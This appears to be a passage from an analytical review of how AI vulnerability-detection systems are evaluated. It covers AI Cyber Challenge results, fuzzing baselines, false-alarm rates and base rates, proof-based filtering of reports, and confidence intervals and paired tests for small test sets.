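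Some of these changes are improvements in the systems, such as better models and engineering. Others made the test easier or gave the systems more time. Separating their effects would require running the 2024 and 2025 systems on the same flaws with the same budget. It would also help to know what share of the semifinal's flaws an ordinary fuzzer could have found, since it could have found more than half of those in the final.

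### Crashes and the final ranking

Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept running for the full 143 hours. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse did almost nothing after the early phases.

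A Wireshark challenge in the third phase probably triggered the first two failures. Building all 47 of Wireshark's harnesses took about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because teams uploaded only selected records of their systems' activity. The systems that kept running also had faults. Team Atlanta's system failed without warning on every challenge based on POI, a Java library for office documents, and Shellphish had set its LLM budget incorrectly.

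Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but only 62% of its inputs and 32% of its patches were correct. The resulting penalty of about 16 points left it 8.7 points behind, and Trail of Bits took second place.

This analysis has many authors who belonged to Team Atlanta, the winning team, and so have an interest in how readers interpret the result. However, it uses the organisers' data, and its other authors include the organisers and members of two rival teams. Its main conclusion also doesn't favour Team Atlanta's detection methods, since it credits much of the victory to reliable engineering.

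A system in the final may have missed a flaw because it examined the code without noticing the flaw, or because it had already stopped working. A low detection rate is therefore good evidence of how the system would perform unattended for six days, but weak evidence of how well it can analyse code.

### Fuzzing without a language model

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the same flaws to find out how much of the contest needed AI. In parallel fuzzing, many copies of a fuzzer run at once and share any input that reaches new code. Nearly every finalist built on a similar method. The researchers gave the fuzzers the right harness for each flaw, ran the experiment three times and counted a flaw as solved if any run triggered it.

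| | Flaws | Solved by fuzzing | Found by a finalist but not by fuzzing | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 (75%) | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 (17%) | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 (54%) | 22 | 7 |

Fuzzing therefore accounts for a large part of what the contest measured. It found three quarters of the C flaws, slightly more than the 29 that Team Atlanta found, so a 70% detection rate on these flaws is not by itself evidence that a system understands code. The comparison is unfair to Team Atlanta, whose system had to choose among harnesses, keep running for six days and divide its resources between challenges.

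The organisers intended some of the flaws to be easy to find. According to their notes, they included shadowsocks-libev, the project with five near-identical overflows, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. Such flaws still count in the denominator of the detection rate, and they raise the rate. Many of the challenges that a fuzzer could solve came in the third phase or later, after some systems had failed.

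The baseline is approximate because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, longer runs, a different fuzzer or better starting inputs might find more flaws. So 34 is a minimum for what fuzzing can find, which makes 22 the most that the finalists could have added.

The 34 and the 22 add up to 56, two more than the 54 that DARPA credits to the teams. If both sources counted in the same way, all seven systems missed two flaws that a plain fuzzer can trigger. The same arithmetic gives the teams a pooled detection rate of 90% to 95% in C and 70% to 78% in Java. DARPA describes success in the two languages as similar, which seems to understate the difference.

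### What the language models added

The 22 flaws that only the finalists found best show what LLMs contributed. To reach many of them, an input must pass a check that randomly altered inputs almost always fail. In one case, the program decompresses its input with zlib, a common compression library. If a fuzzer alters a byte of the compressed data, the program usually rejects the input before reaching the faulty code. A model can read the code, work out what the decompressed data should contain, and write a short Python script that builds and compresses it. Triggering other flaws required text that matched a particular pattern, a correctly structured PDF file or spreadsheet, or a file path disguised by URL encoding.

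Java contained proportionally more of these cases. Java flaws often come from passing untrusted text to a function that should never receive it, so the input has to be meaningful as well as malformed. Fuzzing found only four of the 23 Java flaws, and the finalists found 14 more.

Hints about location also mattered. Of the 22 flaws, 15 were in challenges that supplied a code change, so a model could read a few hundred altered lines and write an input aimed at them. Only seven were in challenges where the system had to search the whole project, even though those challenges contained more flaws overall. The contest therefore gives stronger evidence that LLMs can review a change than that they can search a large codebase unaided.

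Most teams found flaws that the baseline missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the LLMs for this mainly by ruling out other explanations. Only a few teams had added advanced fuzzing methods that did not involve a model, and FuzzingBrain's system, which used only parallel fuzzing and LLMs, still found several of these flaws. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly by rerunning the contest with each system's LLMs switched off.

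42-b3yond-6ug had nearly as many confirmed finds as Team Atlanta, 41 against 43, but spent only $1,100 on LLMs, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400. Its system relied on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. Zhang and colleagues observe that spending on LLMs closely follows the final ranking. But that ranking depends heavily on patches, and a system that crashes early also stops spending, so the pattern is weak evidence that more LLM use finds more flaws.

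The fuzzers and every finalist missed two C flaws, both in curl. Triggering these flaws required the system to carry out encryption or similar calculations, and the models kept making mistakes. Four of the Java failures were in the PDFBox harness with the recurring timeout.

### FuzzingBrain V2's 90%

The contest's challenges and systems are now public, and developers can test newer systems on the challenges. Sheng and colleagues, who include members of the fourth-place team, report that FuzzingBrain V2 found 36 of the 40 C flaws. In the contest, their first version found 14 and Team Atlanta found 29.

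FuzzingBrain V2 had an easier job than the finalists because Sheng and colleagues gave it the harness and sanitizer known to expose each flaw. A finalist had to try many combinations or guess the right one. The researchers say they wanted to measure the system's ability to detect flaws separately from the overhead of running many copies in parallel. In normal use, the system starts a separate worker for each pair of harness and sanitizer, so the test reproduces only the worker that had a chance of finding the flaw.

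This is a sensible way to study the detection method, because with unlimited money and machines the right worker would be running anyway, alongside all the others. In practice, both are limited. Wireshark's 47 harnesses and the system's three sanitizers could require 141 workers instead of one, and building all those harnesses probably crashed two finalists. FuzzingBrain V2 found all 12 Wireshark flaws, including the six in code-change challenges, each in under 25 seconds. Those six results reflect the value of having the right harness ready more than the difficulty of the flaws.

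The time and money also differed. Sheng and colleagues allowed two hours and $150 for each code-change challenge, and four hours and $400 for each whole project. They spent $1,786 on models, more than half on searches for the four flaws that the system never found. Most finalists spent far more, but the $1,786 covers only one worker per challenge and no Java, patches or reports.

The evaluation also used newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), whereas the finalists had used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3. The improvement from 14 to 36 therefore reflects a new design, better models and easier conditions.

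| System | C flaws found, of 40 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 (90%) | Right harness and sanitizer supplied |
| Parallel fuzzing | 30 (75%) | Right harness supplied; best of three runs for each flaw |
| Team Atlanta | 29 (73%) | Contest, unattended |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 26 (65%) | Right harness and sanitizer supplied; up to two hours of human guidance |
| FuzzingBrain, first version | 14 (35%) | Contest, unattended |

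Sheng and colleagues compare FuzzingBrain V2 with the finalists and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, but not with fuzzing alone. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzing result is a more informative comparison because the fuzzers, like FuzzingBrain V2, had the right harness. FuzzingBrain V2 found six more flaws than the fuzzers, a lead of 15 percentage points. Claude Code found four fewer than the fuzzers, even with a person guiding it.

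FuzzingBrain V2 contributes more than its six-flaw lead suggests. Both papers label the flaws in the same way, so the misses can be compared. Of the four flaws that FuzzingBrain V2 missed, Zhang and colleagues list at least three as solvable by fuzzing, one each in libavif, systemd and shadowsocks-libev. FuzzingBrain V2 therefore found at least nine of the ten C flaws that the fuzzers could not find, including the two curl flaws that no finalist had found. For one of the curl flaws, the agent worked out the encryption scheme from the source code and then followed a three-step exchange of messages to reach the fault. Together, the system and the fuzzers would have found at least 39 of the 40 flaws.

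Sheng and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the component that fuzzes around each suspicious point, the system found 19 flaws and none of the 12 they classed as hard. Without the general background fuzzer, it still found 35. Without the tools that let agents observe the running program, it found 28, only one of them hard. These results suggest that the system finds hard flaws through the agents' work on specific suspicions, checked against real executions.

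The results also show how much a fuzzing baseline depends on its resources. The version that found 19 flaws still had the background fuzzer and starting inputs written by a model, but Zhang and colleagues found 30 with plain fuzzing. A developer who used 19 as the baseline would credit the agents with 17 extra flaws instead of six.

Some doubts remain about the 90% rate. Sheng and colleagues give one result for each flaw and mention no repeated runs, although both fuzzers and language models can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With 40 flaws, a different result on just one would change the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Some of the authors had also competed in the final, and they do not describe a separate set of flaws for developing the new system, so they may have tuned its design to flaws they already knew.

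The rate also leaves out the 23 Java flaws, which were the hardest for fuzzing, so it is not comparable to DARPA's 86%, which covers both languages. FuzzingBrain V2 can analyse Java, and Sheng and colleagues report finding flaws in the Java projects Avro and PDFBox, but they give no Java detection rate.

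## False alarms and the rarity of vulnerable code

A detection rate is the share of known flaws that a system finds. It doesn't take the system's other reports into account, so a program that labels every function vulnerable has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Judging a detector also requires knowing what share of its reports are wrong, which depends on both the detector and how rare vulnerable code is.

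### Recall, precision and two rates of false alarm

When a detector judges pieces of code one at a time, there are four possible outcomes. It can flag a vulnerable piece (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag a safe piece (a false positive, FP) or pass it (a true negative, TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

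$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is another name for the detection rate, and the false discovery rate is 100% minus precision. The false-positive rate, which is easily confused with the false discovery rate, divides the false alarms by all the safe code instead of by all the reports. If a detector flags 100 functions out of 10,000 and only one of them is vulnerable, its false discovery rate is 99% and its false-positive rate is about 1%.

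Writers often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) cites a "99.5% false positive rate" for one kind of warning in Python web applications. That figure is the share of warnings that were false, so it is a false discovery rate. Calculating a false positive rate requires a count of the safe pieces of code. A set of labelled functions provides that count, but a whole project does not, because a flaw can lie in one line or in the way several files interact. Tests on whole projects therefore usually report precision or the false discovery rate.

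F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool that flags everything scores badly.

### The base rate

Suppose that 10 of a project's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 vulnerable functions and 5% of the 9,990 safe ones. That is about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its reports are correct.

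If half of the functions are vulnerable, as in many test sets, the same detector has a precision of 95%. For recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a vulnerable share *π*, the general formula is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Code under test | Vulnerable functions | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project above | 10 of 10,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
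| A set with PrimeVul's proportions | 6,968 of 235,768 | 6,271 | 11,440 | 35% |
| A balanced test set | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Even on PrimeVul, a dataset designed to be realistic, this detector's precision would be about twenty times its precision on the project. For half of its warnings on the project to be correct, the detector could flag only 9 of the 9,990 safe functions, a false-positive rate of 0.09%.

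A model that reads functions in isolation may raise many false alarms. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 435 of PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, using four prompts. Depending on the prompt, the model found 25% to 29% of the known flaws and reported at least one flaw in 37% to 52% of the repaired functions. Some of those reports may be right, since a repaired function can contain other flaws. But in 16% to 27% of pairs, the model reported a flaw only in the repaired version, and Walker thinks it implausible that so many repairs introduced new flaws.

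At those rates, checking the 10,000-function project one function at a time would find about three of the ten flaws and flag more than 3,600 safe functions. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because PrimeVul's repaired functions tend to do risky things that ordinary functions don't. The article concludes that a model needs a larger system around it, and Walker's company, ZeroPath, sells such a system as a code scanner. ZeroPath has published the article's code and data.

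### Eleven tools on whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, compared four traditional static analysers, five research tools that build a language model into a fixed analysis procedure, and two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They measured recall on 265 known flaws of eight types, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. They then ran the tools on current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, and estimated what share of the warnings were false.

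| Tool | Recall, C/C++ | Recall, Java | False discovery rate, C/C++ | False discovery rate, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 60% | 64% | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 59% | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | 31% | – | 79% |
| INFERROI (GPT-5.4) | – | 66% | – | 96% |
| LLMDFA (GPT-5.4) | – | 3% | – | 100% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 2% | – | 95% | – |
| KNighter (GPT-5.4) | 0% | – | 96% | – |
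| CodeQL | 14% | 14% | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | 0% | 7% | 100% | 93% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0% | – | 86% | – |
| SpotBugs | – | 15% | – | 86% |

Some tools detect only certain types of flaws. INFERROI's 66% figure, for example, applies only to resource leaks, such as files that a program opens and never closes.

The general agents had the best recall, and Codex raised far fewer false alarms than Claude Code. Across the 24 projects, Codex gave 44 warnings, of which 9 were false, while Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 were false. Codex therefore gave more correct warnings, 35 against 28. It also made more tool calls per warning, 32 against 21, and Li and colleagues think this extra checking helps explain the difference.

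Li and colleagues also used Codex to label 6,442 warnings from all the tools, including its own, as true or false, and it may have accepted its own reasoning too easily. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them. They sampled up to five true and five false warnings for each tool on each project, which should cover all 44 of Codex's warnings. But the 94% covers all tools together, so a good number of the roughly 35 wrong labels could be on Codex's own warnings.

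The study's two precision measurements differ, which is another reason for caution. In the test on known C and C++ flaws, 40% of Codex's warnings counted as correct, compared with 91% on the live projects. The scoring rule probably explains much of this gap. The first test counted a warning about a known vulnerable file as false unless it matched the known flaw, so a correct warning about an unlisted flaw was scored as a false alarm.

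Of the warnings labelled, 5,896 (92%) were false. The noisiest tools dominate this total, so it is a poor guide to how any particular tool performs. Nearly a third of the false warnings came from IRIS running on the old GPT-4.

Li and colleagues also sorted the false warnings by cause. In 63%, the tool had misjudged the role of a piece of code, for example by treating a harmless value as attacker-controlled. In 15%, it had not traced the program far enough. Claude Code, for instance, reported a memory leak in Linux because one function returned without freeing some memory, but the function that called it freed that memory. One such mistake can produce thousands of false warnings. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings on the media program gpac, and 4,827 of them arose because the programmers don't check for a null pointer after calling certain functions that, by convention, never return one.

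Missed flaws often had a similar cause. Many projects have their own functions for allocating and freeing memory, and the tools did not recognise them. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of these functions, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL.

False alarms also change which tool is cheaper. Claude Code cost less per warning ($1.77, compared with $2.93 for Codex), but Codex cost less per correct warning (about $3.70, compared with about $8.30 for Claude Code). These figures exclude the time people spend rejecting false warnings. One RepoAudit scan with an older model cost $1,248.

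### Fifteen scanners and the choice of score

Pellew and Raza tested 15 scanners on 26 small, deliberately insecure Python applications, mostly made for teaching. People labelled 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. One kind of trap passes user input to a database function that looks like an unsafe query but neutralises the input automatically. A scanner's report counted as correct if it named the right file, an acceptable flaw type and a line within ten lines of the labelled code.

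The main score was F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 39% | 81% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 50% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 49% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 46% | 57.8 | 47.7 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 93% | 26% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
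| Semgrep | 21% | 18% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk | 28% | 17% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| GitHub SecLab agent | 61% | 8% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| SonarQube | 61% | 7% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Kolega.Dev ranks first on F3 and sixth on F1. Pellew and Raza disclose that they work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev. They have published the labels and every scanner's output, so anyone can recalculate the ranking.

They justify F3 by arguing that a missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. But that time varies a lot, and Stenberg says that assessing a report to curl takes hours or even days. F3 also penalizes false alarms very lightly. A scanner that found every flaw but was wrong in nine reports out of ten would score 18.2 on F1 but 52.6 on F3, which is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's F3 score.

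The recall figures partly measure reliability. Opus 4.6 produced results for only 19 of the 26 applications, and every flaw in the other seven counts as missed. The SecLab agent's recall is low because it chooses three to five kinds of threat for each project and examines only those.

The precision figures would not hold for ordinary software, where flaws are much rarer. The 26 applications total about 20,000 lines, with one flaw every 30 lines. The published rates imply that Kolega.Dev raised roughly 860 false alarms on them and Sonnet 4.6 about 90. If false alarms rose in proportion to the amount of code, Kolega.Dev would raise some 4,300 on a 100,000-line product with 20 flaws and find 16 of the flaws, a precision of 0.4%. Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 460 and find 10, a precision of 2%. Ordinary code probably causes fewer false alarms per line than code written to be insecure, so these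 estimates are pessimistic, but precision would still fall sharply.

### One flaw, one hundred runs

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes having a model search for the same flaw many times. He had already found the flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code could free a record of the logged-in user and then use it again. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it which type of flaw to look for, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could not run the code.

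In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and produced 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the difference.) About 22% of its reports were correct. When given 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the flaw in only one run of 100.

Running o3 more times raises its chance of finding this flaw. If the runs are independent, 28 of them have a 90% chance of producing at least one correct report, but they also produce about eight false ones. The correct reports all describe the same flaw, while the false ones may all be different, so after removing duplicates a reviewer could face one correct report and eight false ones.

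Heelan could sort the reports quickly because he already knew the flaw o3 was meant to find. In the runs with more code, he noticed a report of a similar flaw that was new to him and proved to be real. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio in those runs at about 1 to 50. Some of o3's earlier reports had also correctly noted that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He doubted that he would have read every report closely enough to notice this, given how many were wrong.

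The model is now old, and the results cover two flaws in one program. Current agents can search the code, run it and test suspected flaws before reporting them.

### Filtering reports by proof

The usual reply to these figures is that false alarms matter much less if the system has to prove each flaw. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), which used agents on operating systems, firmware and web applications, reports that running the code to check suspected flaws greatly reduces false reports. With proof as a second stage, the first stage can flag far too much code, as long as the second rejects nearly all the mistakes.

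Antiproof, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, works this way. A language model writes search rules based on past vulnerabilities, and the rules flag anything similar. According to Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, the system detected 64 of 66 known flaws, but its rules flagged 32,705 places in the process, about 500 for each known flaw. On 50 widely used projects, the numbers shrank as follows:

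- The rules flagged 17,574 candidates.
- For 1,212 of them, an agent produced a proof of vulnerability, meaning a test that makes a specially prepared copy of the program crash.
- For 510, an agent showed that an attacker could gain something from a realistic installation, such as reading a private file.

The last step uses a check that a model cannot pass with a persuasive explanation alone. To test for a file-reading flaw, a small program puts a random secret in a file that outsiders should not be able to read. The agent attacks over the network, and the system accepts its proof only if the agent returns the secret. People review the check once and can then reuse it for many flaws.

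The two kinds of proof can give very different totals. In FreeBSD, 180 candidates passed the crash test, but only 3 passed the attack test. In the emulator QEMU, the numbers were 36 and 0. Some of those crashes may be harmless, and others may be exploitable in ways the agent missed. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 of the 510 for manual review, so the total depends on how faithfully the test installations copy real ones.

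OpenAnt used a similar process. On eight projects, its model flagged 376 functions, and 190 remained after the same model tried to plan a realistic attack on each. Korda and Evron report that automatic tests then reproduced 144 of these. In OpenSSL, a heavily studied encryption library, the model flagged 28 functions, 3 remained after the attack planning, and the tests reproduced 1.

When vulnerabilities are rare, the filter that checks reports must be very accurate. Suppose an agent can prove 8 of the 9 true reports from the 10,000-function project. If its test also wrongly accepts 1% of the 500 false reports, 5 false reports remain and precision is 62%. If the test wrongly accepts only 0.1%, precision is 94%. A sanitizer crash is nearly that reliable as evidence of a memory error, but a test that a model writes for itself may not be.

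Requiring proof doesn't help a system find flaws it never suspected, and it discards real flaws that the system can't trigger. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) checks findings by replaying them to see whether Windows crashes. Together, the models it tested found only 58 of 228 known flaws, or 25%.

### Flaws that resist automatic proof

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to prove, because sanitizers detect them. Antiproof extends automatic proof to flaws that let an attacker run code, read or write files, make a server send requests, bypass a login or put a service out of action. These cover nine of the ten types of flaw that attackers exploited most in 2025, by Shakevsky and colleagues' count. The tenth is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Antiproof doesn't cover it because its checks monitor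 the server, and an attacker may control what happens in a browser. OpenAnt reproduced 10 of its 17 cross-site scripting findings, but with tests that a model wrote for each case.

Flaws that depend on timing are also hard to confirm. Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in Linux networking that appears only when one thread changes a list while another is partway through it. Fuzzing and code review had missed it for four years. Even after a fuzzer triggered a crash, the crash report included no reliable way to reproduce it, and an agent needed several hours and many failed attempts to confirm the cause. Flaws that involve several services, special hardware or an outside company's login system are similarly difficult because the tester must first build a realistic copy of all of them.

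Permission errors are often easy to trigger, but it is hard to judge whether the behaviour is a flaw. A program might show one user another user's invoice by mistake or because accountants need that access, and it behaves the same way in both cases. Zorz (2026) reports in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that GitHub's security team uses AI to look for authorisation flaws and that a researcher checks every report.

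### Precision figures in late 2026

The best published precision for a leading system is 94.2%, for reviewed Claude findings. This is far better than any static analyser in Li and colleagues' study, but it covers only the findings selected for review. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, pointed out that nobody could tell how typical Anthropic's early successes were without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output. In May, Leano (2026), writing for a company that sells a competing scanner, said in *Xint's False Positive Rate* that the false-alarm rate for the latest frontier models was unknown.

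Filtering can remove a large share of the output even from recent models. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when the security company Echo tested three such models in November, filtering reduced 446 raw findings to 121 distinct potential issues. The discarded findings included duplicates and documented behaviour as well as false alarms, so the reduction does not measure the models' precision.

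Precision also depends on whether an ordinary bug counts as a correct report. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude to scan nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser and sent 112 reports to its maker, Mozilla. Most led to fixes, but only 22 concerned security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The project's precision was therefore high if all bugs count, but about 20% if only vulnerabilities do.

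## What a small test set can show

FuzzingBrain V2 detected 36 of 40 flaws, a rate of 90%. On another 40 flaws of the same kind, it might have found 33 or 38. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It hardly matters in a test with thousands of cases, but many tests of vulnerability detection have only a few dozen. ZeroDayBench, for example, has 22.

### The interval around a detection rate

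Suppose a system can find 80% of all flaws of some kind. If someone tests it on 40 of them chosen at random, it will find 32 on average, but about one time in 13 it will find 36 or more by chance. So 36 finds are compatible with a true rate of 80%, but hardly with a true rate of 60%, which would produce 36 or more finds less than once in 30,000 tests.

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that are compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, includes every rate *p* that satisfies:

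$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of flaws in the test and *p̂* is the share that the system found. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, and *z* sets how much luck to allow for. With *z* = 1.96, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of tests. Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

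$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 36 of 40, the Wilson interval is (0.9 + 0.048 ± 0.105) / 1.096, or about 77% to 96%. It extends further below 90% than above it because a rate can't exceed 100%. A simpler textbook formula, *p̂* plus or minus *z* standard errors, is unreliable when the rate is near 0% or 100%. If a system finds 21 flaws out of 21, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's formula gives 85% to 100%.

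Adding flaws to the test set narrows the confidence interval only slowly. Halving its width takes about four times as many flaws, and estimating a detection rate of 90% to within three percentage points takes nearly 400.

The interval accounts for chance in which flaws entered the test and in how each attempt went. It assumes the flaws are a random sample of the ones we care about, but the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws are not, because the organisers made most of them by hand. It also does not account for wrong labels, tuning on the test flaws, or help such as the harness that Sheng and colleagues supplied for each flaw. If that help added ten percentage points to the rate, the whole interval is ten points too high for anyone working without it.

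### Anthropic's 21 logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is a good example of what a small test can and cannot establish. A logic bug violates an invariant, a rule that the software should follow. For instance, compressing and then decompressing a file should leave it unchanged. Breaking such a rule often causes no crash.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test set of 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if any of them produced a different output or return value in the unpatched and patched versions.

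This oracle adapts CyberGym's comparison of two versions to bugs that don't crash. Suppose a database query returns five rows before the repair and six after it. The difference shows that the query touches the repaired behaviour, and nobody has to specify the right answer. But the method only works for bugs that someone has already repaired. It also ignores whether an attacker could use the bug, so these results are not strictly detection rates for vulnerabilities.

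The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning about the broken rule. An input that succeeded by luck would score just as well, and this could happen with 1,000 submissions. The grader ran only after each run had ended, so a model couldn't use the results to improve its guesses. Wrong inputs didn't lower the score, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Anthropic tested four methods with Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, an agent reads the code and tests its suspicions. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code obeys its rules, and a gap in the argument may reveal a bug. The other two methods combine the model with older tools. One runs a fuzzer with checks that the model supplies. The other uses symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would bring the program to a given point. The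 model had to infer the relevant rule from the code in the blind setting but was given it in the informed setting. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted each find once.

| Method | Found blind, of 21 | Found informed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |
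| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

According to Pogorelec, the model found the 13 bugs while reading the source code, before the symbolic execution engine confirmed two of them. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, credits all 13 to symbolic execution. The whole procedure found 13 bugs, but the two confirmations are a better measure of what the engine contributed.

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. The table gives results for five of them, with Wilson intervals. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from Antipov.

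| Model | Found, of 21 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 5% | 1% to 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 24% | 11% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 | 52% | 32% to 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 | 62% | 41% to 79% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 | 71% | 50% to 86% |

The intervals are so wide that Mythos 5 might find a third of such bugs or nearly three quarters.

A model's training data may also have included descriptions of a bug. To check for this, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code, and Antipov reports that newer models recalled some of them. More of the bugs were public when Anthropic trained the newer models, so part of the rise from 1 to 15 may come from memory. The check probably misses some cases, because a model that can't describe a bug from memory may still recognise the faulty lines in the code. Anthropic had the same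 doubt about an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of historical Firefox flaws.

While looking for the 21 bugs, the models found 316 others in the same old versions, across all methods. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers. A model that missed a listed bug may therefore have found several real ones that didn't count toward its score. Adding the 189 known bugs to the test set would bias it in Claude's favor, because Claude models found all of them.

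### Comparing two systems on the same bugs

Mythos 5.2 found four more bugs than Mythos 5. Their intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the newer model is better, because both models tried the same bugs. A paired test counts only the bugs that one model found and the other missed, since the rest favour neither model.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 found everything that Mythos 5 found, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four bugs would have been as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. The chance of all four going the same way, whichever way that is, would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the *p*-value, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. In general, if one system alone found *b* bugs and the other alone found a larger number *c*, the formula is:

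$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{b}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The lowest possible *p* for a lead of four bugs is 0.125. If Mythos 5.2 found six bugs that Mythos 5 missed, and missed two that Mythos 5 found, the lead would still be four but *p* would be 0.29. The smallest result that brings *p* below 0.05 is six bugs found only by one model and none found only by the other.

| Comparison | Finds | Lowest possible *p* |
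|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 13 and 15 | 0.5 |
| Proofs and code review, both blind | 8 and 11 | 0.25 |
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 | 11 and 15 | 0.125 |
| Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 | 5 and 11 | 0.03 |
| Code review, blind and informed | 11 and 20 | 0.004 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 1 and 15 | 0.0001 |

The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 is too large to be luck. Even if Mythos 5.2 missed the one bug that Sonnet 4.5 found, *p* would be only 0.0005. It would stay below 0.05 if we also excluded seven of Mythos 5.2's 15 finds as coming from memory alone. The results also establish that telling the model the rule helps. But the test is too small to rank the newest models, or to show that code review beats proofs when the model works blind. A *p*-value of 0.125 means that 21 bugs were too few to tell whether two models differ, so it isn't evidence that they are equally good.

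The same test casts doubt on FuzzingBrain V2's lead over plain fuzzing. The system found nine or ten flaws that the fuzzers missed, and the fuzzers found three or four that it missed, which gives a *p*-value of 0.15 to 0.18.

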